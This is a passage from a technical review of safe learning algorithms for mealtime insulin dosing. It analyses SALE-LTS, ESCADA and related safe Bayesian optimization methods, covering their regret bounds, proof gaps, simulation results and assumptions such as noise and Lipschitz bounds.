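| 3 U | 172.2 | 71.7 | 100.5 to 243.9 | fails the upper limit |
| 4 U | 142.4 | 32.1 | 110.3 to 174.5 | passes |
| 5 U | 112.6 | 32.1 | 80.5 to 144.7 | passes |
| 6 U | 82.8 | 71.7 | 11.1 to 154.5 | fails the lower limit |

The patient has never taken 6 U, so the margin for 6 U is more than twice the margin for 5 U. The 6 U dose is safe, but it passes only the second line and fails the first. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) uses only the second line, because its problem has an upper limit but no lower limit. Here, that test alone would certify 6 U, but it would also certify dangerously large doses.

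This example uses the radius the theorem requires, which is usable after ten meals. ESCADA's theorem needed more than 200,000 meals in the earlier example.

Linearity also lets the learner apply what it knows to new meals. Suppose the patient eats 30 g for the first time, again starting from 142.5 mg/dl. The best dose is 3 U, and its range is 76.8 to 148.5 mg/dl, so SALE-LTS certifies it immediately. ESCADA's expansion rule would need to start from a safe dose for the 30 g meal.

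### Why every round still needs a known safe dose

Before the first reading, the margin at 5 U is almost 4,000 mg/dl, so no dose passes the test. Demirel and colleagues therefore assume, as they do for ESCADA, that the learner is given some safe doses for each meal.

Linear methods with only an upper limit can often do without this. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) starts from actions so small that their outcome must stay below the limit. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) studies drug doses whose toxicity must stay below a threshold, so a dose of zero is always safe. When there is also a lower limit, an outcome near zero violates it.

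In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) allow any number of linear constraints, so a band can be written as two of them. They note that a learner can avoid all violations only if it knows a safe action beforehand. Without one, their method limits the growth of the total size of the violations to about √N, but this does not rule out severe hypoglycemia from a patient's first dose.

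### The regret bound and its two parts

Demirel and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of SALE-LTS is of order

√N × (ln N)^(3/2) × d^(3/2) × (ln d)^(1/2)

Ignoring logarithmic factors, four times as many meals would halve the average distance from the target. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2016) proved a bound of the same order for maximizing an outcome without safety limits. The linear model's bound is meant to hold for any sequence of meals, while ESCADA's bound with safety limits covers only one meal repeated forever.

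Random draws increase the regret bound by a factor of about √d compared with optimism, because they have to be spread more widely than the ellipsoid. With three weights, the factor is only about 1.7. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) gives examples in which sampling without the extra spread has regret that grows linearly for a number of rounds exponential in d, although Abeille and Lazaric had suspected that the extra spread might not be necessary.

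The proof splits the distance from the target in each round into two parts:

|xᵀw − T| ≤ |xᵀw − xᵀw̃| + |xᵀw̃ − T|

The first part is estimation error, the difference between the true outcome and the outcome under the perturbed weights. The second is the gap between the outcome under the perturbed weights and the target.

In the example, SALE-LTS has certified doses from 3.92 to 5.16 U. Suppose it draws weights of 20 and −27. Under these weights, 5.56 U would hit the target, but SALE-LTS chooses 5.16 U because that is the highest certified dose. The drawn weights predict a result of 123.2 mg/dl for this dose, so the gap to the target is 10.7 mg/dl. The true result is 107.7 mg/dl, so the estimation error is 15.5 mg/dl. The true result is only 4.8 mg/dl from the target because the prediction is above the target and the true result is below the prediction, so the gap and the error partly cancel.

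The estimation error is at most (r + r′)√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where r′ is the furthest that the perturbed weights are likely to be from the estimate. As in the proof for ESCADA, trying an uncertain dose reduces the uncertainty, which limits the total estimation error. The gap to the target is zero whenever some certified dose hits the target under the drawn weights. Once every dose's margin is small, this happens with at least a fixed probability, and the proof uses those rounds to limit the gap in the other rounds. For the early rounds, when some margins are still large, the proof counts the full width of the band as regret.

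The bound is too loose to predict a patient's results. It requires λ to be at least M², which is 144 in the example. With that λ, the part of the bound due to the error in ŵ alone comes to about 144 mg/dl per meal over 450 meals, which is more than the width of the band.

### How the width of the band affects learning time

Demirel and colleagues bound the number of early rounds by

3d / ln(1 + q²) × ln(1 + M²/(λ ln(1 + q²))), with q = G / (2(r + r′))

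G is the smaller of half the width of the band and εM, where ε is how far the weights can be from their true values before some meal has no dose that reaches the target.

When q is small, ln(1 + q²) is close to q², so the bound is approximately 12d(r + r′)²/G² times a logarithm. If half the band width is smaller than εM, halving the band halves G and slightly more than quadruples the bound. If εM is smaller, for instance because the largest permitted dose barely covers the largest meal, narrowing the band has no effect until half its width falls below εM.

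The safety test shows the same relationship. Suppose the patient again alternates between 4 and 5 U. The 5 U dose passes for the usual band once its margin is below 42.5 mg/dl, which takes 6 meals. For a band half as wide, from 91.25 to 146.25 mg/dl, the margin must be below 21.25 mg/dl, which takes 24 meals. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of readings, so halving the margin requires four times as many. The early regret only about doubles, because each early round in the narrower band can add at most half as much regret.

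### A gap in the proof

The argument about early rounds has a flaw. Counting the rounds in which the dose the patient took had a large margin does not show that, after that many rounds, no dose has one. A learner that keeps giving the same dose can have an accurate estimate for that dose and poor estimates for the others. Abeille and Lazaric point out that repeating one action leaves the weights poorly estimated in every other direction.

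A simple case contradicts the regret bound. Suppose the patient eats the same meal every time, and the only known safe dose is 2.75 U, which leaves glucose at exactly 180 mg/dl. Any correct range for that dose reaches at least 180. The patient never takes a different dose, so the learner has no evidence that more insulin lowers glucose and can't certify a larger dose. Glucose stays 67.5 mg/dl above the target at every meal, and regret grows in proportion to N.

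Other work on linear bandits avoids this problem with extra conditions. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) requires the known safe action to be strictly inside the limit. Gangrade and Saligrama's bound for the case with a known safe action multiplies regret by 1 + (that action's shortfall from the best outcome)/(its distance from the nearest limit). Their objective is linear, so the result doesn't cover leveling directly. But if we take the shortfall to be the distance from the target, the factor is 1.8 for a starting dose of 4 U, 4.5 for 3.25 U, and infinite for 2.75 U.

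Amani and colleagues begin with random safe actions so that the learner gets data in every direction. The length of this phase grows with the inverse square of the distance between the best action's outcome and the limit, and band width has a similar effect in SALE-LTS. Varied meals and random draws may often provide enough variety for SALE-LTS too, but its proof doesn't establish this. The safety guarantee holds either way because it depends only on the ellipsoid and the known safe doses.

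### When the response bends

The ellipsoid's guarantee holds only if the response is linear. Suppose each unit of insulin beyond the fifth lowers glucose by 70 mg/dl instead of 30, and the patient has so far eaten only meals that need 5 U or less. The data fit a straight line perfectly, so for an 80 g meal the learner calculates that 6.33 U will bring glucose to 112.5 mg/dl, but the true result is 59 mg/dl.

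More data from small meals would make this worse. In a linear model, every varied set of readings narrows the margins at all doses, even those far outside the range the patient has tried. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel keeps wide margins far from its data, so it would be less likely to certify such a dose.

A milder bend may not harm safety, but it still prevents regret from leveling off. For ordinary maximization, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) describes a method whose regret is of order d√N + e√d × N, where e is the largest error of the linear approximation. With three weights and an error of 5 mg/dl, the second term is about 8.7 mg/dl per meal, ignoring constant factors, however long treatment lasts. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) modifies the algorithm to allow for the error, but its regret still includes a term proportional to N.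 On the simulator's virtual patients, SALE-LTS still kept almost every outcome inside the band.

A designer can sometimes test whether the response is linear. The algorithm in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) builds its ellipsoid on the assumption that it is, and can switch to an ordinary bandit method if that assumption fails. For insulin, however, a thorough test would need doses that the learner can't yet certify as safe.

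The problem is easier to solve if the shape of the curve is known, because the model only has to be linear in the weights. Dragazis and Pacchiano assume a known dose-response curve and learn only how strongly each patient responds. SALE-LTS could similarly use a transformed dose as its input, or include the square of the dose as a fourth input. A fourth weight would increase the d^(3/2) factor in the regret bound by about 50%, and the learner would need more varied doses before its margins became small.

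## What the insulin-dosing simulations found

Demirel and colleagues tested ESCADA and SALE-LTS in 2021 and 2022. They used the same design as in the comparison with GP-UCB, with 30 virtual patients, 30 meals per patient and 15 recommended doses per meal, for a total of 13,500 doses. Here they also ran the algorithms with the safety mechanism, starting with a dose from the bolus calculator.

ESCADA's confidence intervals in these tests extend about 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. The safety theorem requires much wider intervals, so the tests show how the method performs in practice, without the theorem's guarantee. The main run uses a target of 125 mg/dl, the middle of the band. Another run, which separates the age groups, uses 112.5 mg/dl, as the SALE-LTS tests do. The figures below are for the 112.5 mg/dl target unless stated otherwise.

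### How much depends on the starting dose

In the simplest test, a patient eats the same meal 15 times in a row, and the algorithm begins each new meal without any data. Demirel and colleagues used two versions of the calculator, one with settings that often fail and one with settings tuned to each patient.

| Method | Above 180 mg/dl | Below 70 mg/dl | Average glucose (mg/dl) |
|---|---|---|---|
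| Untuned calculator | 14.3% | 6.1% | 144 |
| ESCADA, started from the untuned calculator | 1.5% | 0.3% | 122 |
| Tuned calculator | 0% | 0.2% | 124 |
| ESCADA, started from the tuned calculator | 0.2% | 0.07% | 116 |

When ESCADA started from an untuned calculator, it turned a bad starting dose into a much better treatment, but it still broke the limits more often than the tuned calculator, which does not learn. When ESCADA started from the tuned calculator, it was no safer overall than that calculator alone. In 13,500 meals, ESCADA caused about 9 lows and 27 highs, while the calculator caused about 27 lows and no highs. Having fewer lows is probably worth the extra highs, since low glucose is the more urgent danger. ESCADA more clearly improved how close glucose stayed to the target. For example, the average for adults fell from 134.7 to 117.7 mg/dl.

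With a target of 125 mg/dl, neither the tuned calculator nor ESCADA started from it broke a limit at all.

Most of the safety in these runs therefore came from the tuned starting dose. In the SALE-LTS tests, Demirel and colleagues adjusted the calculator for each virtual patient until more than 99% of its doses were safe. Tuning a calculator that way on a real patient would mean giving some unsafe doses first. *Robust Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2023) treats the tuning itself as a learning problem, using an open-source version of the simulator to look for an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio and a correction factor that still work when the estimates are somewhat wrong.

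The 27 highs also suggest that ESCADA's certification sometimes failed. The tuned calculator's doses never led to a high, so the doses that did must be ones ESCADA added, unless noise pushed some safe outcomes over the limit.

### Starting from an unsafe dose

With the untuned calculator, the initial dose, which was supposed to be safe, was unsafe for about a fifth of the meals. ESCADA usually recovered quickly. Overall, 1.8% of outcomes were outside the band, compared with the 1.4% that would have been if all 14 doses after the calculator's had been safe.

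ESCADA's published expansion rule can't explain this. If the confidence intervals are correct, the rule can't use an unsafe dose to certify others, so ESCADA should have been stuck. Either some of the intervals were wrong or the code certifies doses more loosely than the published rule does. The results for children suggest that ESCADA sometimes moved away from the calculator's dose before it had any readings. The calculator's first doses alone would have caused lows after 1.2% of the children's meals, but ESCADA caused them after 0.9%. The recovery helped the virtual patients, but the safety proof doesn't cover it, and it might not happen with a different patient or kernel.

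A small amount of past data also made up for bad starting doses. Demirel and colleagues gave ESCADA ten past readings per patient, which they say a patient could collect in a week. With a target of 125 mg/dl, this cut the share of highs from 2.9% to 1.4% and the share of lows from 0.3% to almost zero.

### With and without the safety mechanism

TACO alone can choose any dose, so comparing ESCADA with it shows what the safety mechanism adds. These results are for a target of 125 mg/dl, with ESCADA started from the untuned calculator. In the mixed test, each patient eats all 30 meals before repeating any, and one model learns from all of them.

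| Method | Same meal repeated: above 180 | Same meal repeated: below 70 | Mixed meals: above 180 | Mixed meals: below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 6.0% | 7.0% | 0.63% | 0.15% |
| ESCADA | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.70% | 0.06% |

When the same meal repeats, the safety mechanism prevents nearly all hypoglycemia. Adding it to Thompson sampling also cut hypoglycemia from 5.7% to 0.5% of meals. This safe version performed about as well as ESCADA, so having a safe set mattered more than the rule for choosing doses within it.

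Mixing the meals improved every algorithm's results, TACO's most of all. The learner starts from scratch 900 times in the repeated-meal test, once for each combination of patient and meal, but only 30 times in the mixed test, where each reading also provides information about similar meals.

As a result, the mechanism made little difference to the total number of violations with mixed meals. TACO broke a limit after about 105 of 13,500 meals and ESCADA after about 103. Demirel and colleagues write that the algorithms without the mechanism still had notably worse error frequencies, but their figures support this only for lows (about 20 for TACO and 8 for ESCADA). ESCADA also had higher total regret than TACO, because the mechanism kept it near a poor starting dose until it could certify a better one.

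### Worse results in children

The averages hide a large difference between age groups. Each cell below gives the share of meals followed by high blood glucose, then the share followed by low blood glucose. These simulations repeated the same meal and used a target of 112.5 mg/dl.

| Method | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator | 15.8% / 0% | 13.2% / 0% | 14.0% / 18.4% |
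| ESCADA, from untuned | 0.7% / 0% | 1.9% / 0% | 1.9% / 0.9% |
| Tuned calculator | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.6% |
| ESCADA, from tuned | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.6% / 0.2% |

All of the lows in this table are in children. A likely reason is that one unit of insulin lowers glucose more in a smaller body. With a correction factor of 30 mg/dl per unit, the safe doses for a band of 110 mg/dl span 3.7 U. With a factor of 100, they span only 1.1 U, so a dosing error that would keep an adult within the band can take a child out of it.

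The target's distance from the limits also affected the results. When Demirel and colleagues raised the adults' target to 140 mg/dl, closer to the upper limit, the untuned calculator caused highs after 38% of meals. ESCADA caused highs after 5.4% of meals when it started from the untuned calculator, and still caused none when it started from the tuned one.

### SALE-LTS in the first round and after

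All the SALE-LTS tests use mixed meals and a tuned calculator. The first round is the first dose for each patient and meal, 900 doses in all. The algorithm has the least data in this round.

| Method | First round: above 180 | First round: below 70 | All rounds: above 180 | All rounds: below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned calculator | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Without the safety mechanism | 5.4% | 19.0% | 0.86% | 2.26% |
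| SALE-LTS | 0% | 0.1% | 0.007% | 0.059% |

In the first round, 99.9% of outcomes were inside the band with the safety mechanism and 75.6% without it. The version without the mechanism had more than half of its violations in this round, which contains only a fifteenth of the doses. SALE-LTS avoided them by staying close to the calculator's doses until it had enough data to move away.

The calculator was already 99.8% safe, so here too safety improved only slightly in absolute terms, from about 27 lows to 8 lows and one high. Accuracy improved more than safety. With SALE-LTS, glucose averaged 114.9 mg/dl over all rounds with a standard deviation of 9.9, compared with 123.0 and 17.5 for the calculator.

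This safety mechanism reduced regret, unlike ESCADA's. The version without it had the highest regret of the three methods for roughly the first 100 doses, while SALE-LTS had the lowest. The difference is probably due to the starting doses. A learner that has to stay near a good dose loses little and avoids the high-regret mistakes of early exploration.

### The comparisons with clinicians

Both papers also compare the algorithm with clinicians on five virtual patients. For each patient, the clinicians saw 20 past meals with the dose and resulting glucose, then chose doses for 20 new meals. The algorithm had the same 20 examples.

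SALE-LTS kept 92% of outcomes in the band, compared with 85% for an untuned calculator and 59% for the clinicians. It did not update its model during the test. All of the outcomes outside the band were too high. Average glucose was 146.8 mg/dl for SALE-LTS, 158.2 for the calculator and 176.4 for the clinicians.

The algorithm's lead over the calculator was seven meals out of 100, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the clinicians was too large to be chance, but the task was unlike their normal work. They could not talk to the patient, try a cautious dose and adjust it later, or look at a continuous glucose trace. They also caused no episodes of low glucose, and may have aimed for higher glucose on purpose, as the clinical goals would encourage.

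The ESCADA comparison used five virtual adults. The clinicians did slightly worse than the calculator, and ESCADA did much better than both. But Demirel and colleagues show these results only as a plot of glucose levels and do not give violation rates.

### What one reading leaves out

ESCADA evaluates each dose by a single glucose reading 150 minutes after the meal, so it misses earlier highs and later lows that occur while the insulin is still working.

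The measurement time can also change which dose looks best. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) tests 11 doses on one virtual adult from the same simulator and treats the readings at 90 and 180 minutes as two separate objectives. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle instead use a continuous monitor, so their algorithm can detect low glucose at any time. It tries to reduce the highest reading after the meal while keeping glucose above 70 mg/dl, but it does not enforce an upper limit.

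The tests of ESCADA and SALE-LTS also treat each meal separately. The glucose level before a meal is part of the scenario and doesn't depend on the previous dose. In real use, a second injection can add to insulin that is still active from the first. Kwon and colleagues simulate repeated meals and doses, and their simulator blocks any mealtime dose within 60 minutes of the last one.

The virtual patients are also more predictable than real ones. For a given patient, meal and dose, the simulator always computes the same glucose level, and experimenters add noise to imitate an imperfect meter. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes its patients less predictable by varying mealtimes and adding errors of up to 10% to the initial insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. Its patients also lose half their insulin sensitivity between 4 and 8 each morning. In the running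 example, a unit of insulin would then lower glucose by 15 mg/dl instead of 30, and the usual 5 U would leave the patient at 187.5 mg/dl, above the band.

Patients also misjudge what they eat. If the patient in the running example counts an 80 g meal as 104 g, an error of 30%, a correctly tuned calculator recommends 7.9 U, and glucose then falls to about 65 mg/dl.

### Tests since 2022

No other group appears to have repeated the ESCADA or SALE-LTS tests, but researchers have tested related methods under harder conditions. The closest study is *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its algorithm also models glucose with a Gaussian process, but it predicts the whole curve after a meal and constrains the model so that insulin lowers glucose and carbohydrate raises it. The algorithm chooses the dose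 with the lowest expected penalty, which is larger for predicted glucose below the target than above it, but it doesn't certify that the dose will keep glucose within the limits.

The test of the algorithm covered the simulator's ten adults over four days, with carbohydrate counts that were wrong by up to 30%. A standard calculator chose the doses for the first two days, and the algorithm chose them for the last two. The table compares the median time in range over the last two days for patients switched to the algorithm and patients who stayed on the calculator.

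| Condition | Calculator | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meals | 85.9% | 90.1% |
| A skipped meal and an extra one | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Background insulin 20% too low | 71.7% | 84.7% |
| Background insulin 10% too high | 89.8% | 89.4% |

The calculator had nearly ideal settings for each patient, yet glucose was above 180 mg/dl about 14% of the time even with regular meals. In the ESCADA tests, a tuned calculator caused no highs. The two figures measure different things, and the counting errors account for part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that a perfect score at 150 minutes is weak evidence about glucose levels during the rest of the day.

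Cai and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the hospital records of 40 patients with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2. No patient received the doses it recommended. For mealtime insulin, 65% of its doses for type 1 and 73% for type 2 were within 20% of what the doctors had given. This shows that the recommendations were plausible, but not what patients' glucose levels would have been on those doses.

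On the same records, an ordinary Gaussian process without the two built-in facts made predictions consistent with those facts in only 68% of cases for type 1 and 59% for type 2. In some examples it moved the dose in the wrong direction. ESCADA's model has no such facts built in either, so its success in the simulator, where the response to insulin is stable and the readings are fairly clean, may not carry over to a few days of data from a real patient.

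The type 2 records come from a randomized trial, published in 2024, of a different learning algorithm for mealtime insulin. ESCADA and SALE-LTS do not appear to have been tested in a trial with patients.

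## When the assumptions behind the guarantee do not hold

ESCADA's safety theorem promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every recommended dose is safe. The promise depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Role in the proof | How it can fail with insulin |
|---|---|---|
| A known bound L on the norm of the response | Sets the width of the intervals and the length of each step | Nobody knows the number for a given patient |
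| Independent Gaussian noise of known size, the same for every meal and dose | Sets the width of the intervals | Patients miscount carbohydrate, and the error grows with the meal |
| A safe starting dose for every possible meal | Gives the induction its first step | The bolus calculator may be wrong |
| A response that stays the same | Keeps old readings and old certified doses valid | Insulin sensitivity changes with the time of day and with illness |

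In the running example, one gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 2 mg/dl. A 10% counting error therefore shifts glucose by 4 mg/dl for a 20 g meal and by 16 mg/dl for an 80 g meal. The simulations showed the effect of unsafe starting doses but left the other three assumptions largely untested.

### How wide the intervals have to be

The theorem's intervals extend √β standard deviations on either side of the prediction, with β = 2L² + 300γ(ln(n/δ))³. After 15 meals with δ = 0.05, the cubed logarithm is about 186. Even with γ = 1 and without the 2L² term, β is about 55,700, so the interval is ±236 standard deviations. For that interval to fit within a band of 110 mg/dl, the standard deviation of the glucose prediction would have to be at most about 0.23 mg/dl. The true multiple is higher, because a single reading brings γ to 1.4 in the earlier invented model.

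Most of this caution comes from an old proof technique. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a newer formula, which they derive from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

multiplier = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

B is a bound on the norm of the response, R measures the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried inputs. In the invented model, with noise of 10 mg/dl and 15 readings, everything after B in the formula is between 3.4 and 7.0, depending on how varied the doses were. If B is 10, the interval for a dose becomes narrower than the band after six readings of that dose, compared with more than 200,000 under ESCADA's formula.

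Designers have mostly skipped both formulas and picked a constant multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type method that used a valid bound. They found multipliers of 2 in drone experiments by Berkenkamp and colleagues, 3 in GoSafe and 4 in work by Sukhija and colleagues. The ESCADA tests used about 3.2. Demirel has published the code with saved simulator results, so other researchers could rerun those tests with wider intervals.

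With a constant multiplier, the proof still shows that every recommended dose is safe if every interval contains the true glucose level and L is correct. But the theorem no longer gives a probability that all the intervals contain the true level. If the patient's response were a random draw from the Gaussian process, an interval of 3.2 standard deviations would be right for about 99.9% of single predictions. The theorem's original guarantee is stronger because it covers all predictions at once and any response within the norm bound, however untypical.

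### A norm that nobody can calculate

The designer can use the newer formula only if they know B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that gives an upper bound from ordinary knowledge about a system. Some require the function's exact values at many inputs and generally give only lower bounds. Others relate the norm to how rapidly the function oscillates, which helps intuition but doesn't give a numerical bound.

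In the running example, suppose the model predicts 112.5 mg/dl at every dose before it has any data. Glucose without insulin is 262.5 mg/dl, which is 150 mg/dl or 3.75 standard deviations higher, so the norm must be at least 3.75. More readings can raise this minimum, but they can't rule out an irregularity between the tried doses that would make the norm much larger.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) also argue, in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, that established engineering knowledge currently gives no reliable bound on the norm. A designer cannot find a good value by trial and error either, because those trials would also have to be safe.

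Fiedler and colleagues tested how much a wrong bound matters by generating 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and running each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The tests used only a lower limit, and the Lipschitz constant was always correct. LoSBO, in the last row, is their own method, which doesn't use the norm for safety.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
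|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The highest failure counts, 2,862 and 1,338 in 10,000 runs, come from the worst of the 100 functions. Even with B set far too low, the average failure rate stayed under the 1% that the user had requested. But the theorem guarantees that rate for every function, and a low average does little to protect a patient whose response resembles the worst one.

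Setting B very high is safe, but it prevents many runs from starting. Nearly a third of the runs never started when B equaled the true norm, and two thirds never started when B was twice the true norm.

In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 100 noisy readings and checked whether an interval of two standard deviations contained the whole function. It failed to do so in 27% of cases on average, and the failure rate varied greatly between functions. The readings came from only a quarter of the range they checked, so extrapolation probably explains many of the failures, but a safe learner also has to extrapolate.

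A wrong kernel can cause violations too. In one test, the model assumed that outcomes stay similar over four times the true distance. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the overall rate can't be higher than the rate for the worst function.

All of these functions are artificial, and a constant multiplier can work well on a real problem. Menn and colleagues saw no violations from SafeOpt-MC in simulations of their car controller, with 100 runs per experiment. But a designer can't tell in advance whether a constant multiplier will work well on their problem.

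### A Lipschitz constant that is too small

In ESCADA, L also determines how large each step can be. The true slope in the running example is 30 mg/dl per unit. Suppose the designer assumes it is 20, and each trial again narrows the interval to 10 mg/dl on either side of the true value.

| Dose tried | Certified with L = 30 | Certified with L = 20 | Glucose at the two ends with L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
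| 4 U | 3.08 to 4.92 U | 2.63 to 5.38 U | 183.8 and 101.3 mg/dl |
| 4.58 U | 3.08 to 6.08 U | 2.33 to 6.83 U | 192.5 and 57.5 mg/dl |
| 5 U | 3.92 to 6.08 U | 3.38 to 6.63 U | 161.3 and 63.8 mg/dl |

Every step is now 50% too long. The method certifies as safe a dose that is too small after the trial of 4 U, a dose that is too large after the trial of 5 U, and one of each after the trial of 4.58 U, which is in the middle of the band.

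Wide intervals partly make up for an L that is too low, so more data can make the error in L more dangerous by narrowing them. With intervals of ±10 mg/dl, an L of 25 would do no harm here, but if repeated readings narrow the intervals to ±2 mg/dl, L has to be at least 29.

A band leaves less room for this kind of mistake than a single limit. With only a floor, smaller insulin doses are safe whatever L is, and a designer who doubts L can keep glucose well above the floor. In a band, moving away from one limit means moving toward the other, and no glucose level inside the band is more than 55 mg/dl from the nearer limit. Choosing a large L as a precaution is also more restrictive in a band, because the band's width limits each step.

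The band still limits how bad a single mistake can be. With L = 20, ESCADA never certifies a dose that takes this patient below 57.5 mg/dl. After a trial of 3 U, a learner that checks only the lower limit would certify 7.63 U, which leaves glucose at 33.8 mg/dl.

### Safety from a slope and a noise bound

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It takes the latest reading y, subtracts the largest possible measurement error E, and certifies a new action if

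y − E − L × distance ≥ floor

The Gaussian process only helps to choose among the certified actions, so a designer can change its kernel or multiplier halfway through without affecting safety. If L and E are correct, no trial can break the limit. LoSBO also performed better than SafeOpt did with the correct norm, because LoSBO could use narrow intervals to decide what to try next.

Fiedler and colleagues prove this for a floor. Menn and colleagues extended the proof to any number of constraints, each with its own L and E. They don't discuss a lower and an upper limit on the same variable, but it seems to follow directly that a designer could add

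y + E + L × distance ≤ ceiling

For insulin, a doctor can at least judge L, because Demirel and colleagues tie it to the patient's correction factor. But that factor is an estimate, and measuring the slope by experiment requires doses that are already safe. Menn and colleagues estimated their constants from simulations and expert knowledge, so their guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

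The noise bound, E, is a bigger obstacle in a narrow band. Because the band is only 110 mg/dl wide, no reading can certify any new dose if E is 55 mg/dl or more. For a reading at the target of 112.5, the cutoff is 42.5. If the patient can misjudge a 60 g meal by 30%, which shifts glucose by 36 mg/dl, and the meter can be off by another 10, then E is 46, and even a reading exactly at the target after a dose of 5 U cannot certify a new dose. Fiedler and colleagues note that E may vary with the action and over time. It could likewise be smaller for smaller meals, since a 30% error on a 20 g meal shifts glucose by only 12 mg/dl.

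Measurement errors can also exceed the bound the designer assumed. During Menn and colleagues' test drives, a communication fault sent false measurements to the algorithm. The car stayed within its limits, but a bound on ordinary sensor noise wouldn't cover such a fault.

LoSBO has not been proven to explore the whole reachable range. Fiedler and colleagues suspect it could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they never saw this happen.

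### Sampling the noise

If the noise has no hard limit, a designer may still be able to simulate it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, draws random errors from a noise model and uses the largest as the bound for that round. With the paper's settings and a single function, this takes 71 draws in the first round and 114 in the tenth. These draws give 99.9% confidence that a new error exceeds its bound at most 10% of the time. The noise can be larger for some actions than for others and can include rare extreme errors, so the method could represent miscounted meals.

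In a simulation with such noise, the standard method broke the limit and the new one didn't. However, the standard method was run with a noise value of 0.00001, far below the actual level. The test shows that a wrong noise model is dangerous, but not that the standard method would fail with a larger value.

The method still requires a value for the norm. The paper sets it to 1 in every experiment and doesn't explain how anyone would know this for the simulated robot arm. Repeating a dose doesn't average out the noise, because the multiplier grows about as fast as the standard deviation shrinks.

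The proof also appears to have a gap. It limits the chance of an excessive error to 10% in each round, but then applies the same limit to the chance of a violation over the whole run. With 15 independent rounds, the chance of at least one excessive error could be as high as 79%, although one such error does not necessarily make an interval wrong.

The method accepts several constraints, so a designer could presumably write the glucose band as two of them. The paper doesn't consider this case.

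### Sampling whole response curves

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do without both the norm and the Lipschitz constant, which they say is usually unknown as well. Their designer supplies a recipe for generating random response curves. In each round, the algorithm

1. draws many random curves,
2. adjusts each one to fit the readings so far, after subtracting a randomly drawn error from each reading,
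3. takes the lowest and highest values of the curves at each action as the ends of its interval.

The curves can even contain sudden jumps. In an example with 1,000 possible actions, the basic version of the method needed 21,338 curves, but only 41 of them affected the result. A refined version first checks how many curves matter and finished with 674 curves.

Tokmak and colleagues used the method to tune a real Furuta pendulum, the pole on a rotating arm that GoSafe also balanced. Over 20 trials, the arm stayed within its limit of 90 degrees from the center, and the pole stayed within its limit of 45 degrees from upright.

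The algorithm compares only the lower end of each interval with a safety threshold. But the guarantee covers both ends, so it should be possible to check the upper limit with the same glucose model, as ESCADA does. The paper doesn't test this inference.

The guarantee holds for each trial separately, with a 10% chance of failure per trial in the experiments. To keep the total risk over 15 doses below 5%, a designer could allow a 0.33% risk per dose, which would require roughly 30 times as many curves.

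The method also replaces an unknown number with a procedure for generating curves, and the guarantee depends on that procedure being right. For insulin, a designer might generate the curves from a simulator's virtual patients, but the guarantee wouldn't extend to a real patient who responds differently from all of them. The adjustment in step 2 is also an assumption, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that it generally doesn't produce the distribution that Bayes' rule would give.

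### When the patient changes

All of these methods assume that the response stays the same. Suppose the patient in the running example has taken 5 U at ten identical meals, with glucose at 112.5 mg/dl each time. Then the patient's insulin sensitivity rises by a third, so each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dl instead of 30. The usual 5 U now leaves glucose at 62.5 mg/dl, and the right dose is now 3.75 U.

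The model gives the new reading no more weight than each of the old ones. Its prediction for 5 U falls only to 108 mg/dl, with an interval of about 98 to 118 mg/dl at 3.2 standard deviations, so it still classifies 5 U as safe just after that dose has caused hypoglycemia. If its predictions for nearby doses shift by the same amount, TACO reduces the next dose by only 0.15 U, which leaves glucose at 68.5 mg/dl, still below the band. ESCADA never removes a dose from its safe set, so its safety mechanism does not prevent this.

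A designer could include the time of day in the context, so the model can learn a daily pattern. ESCADA would then need a safe starting dose for each meal at each time of day. Including the time of day wouldn't help with an illness, which can change the response at any time.

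## Delayed effects: reinforcement learning and checks on predicted glucose

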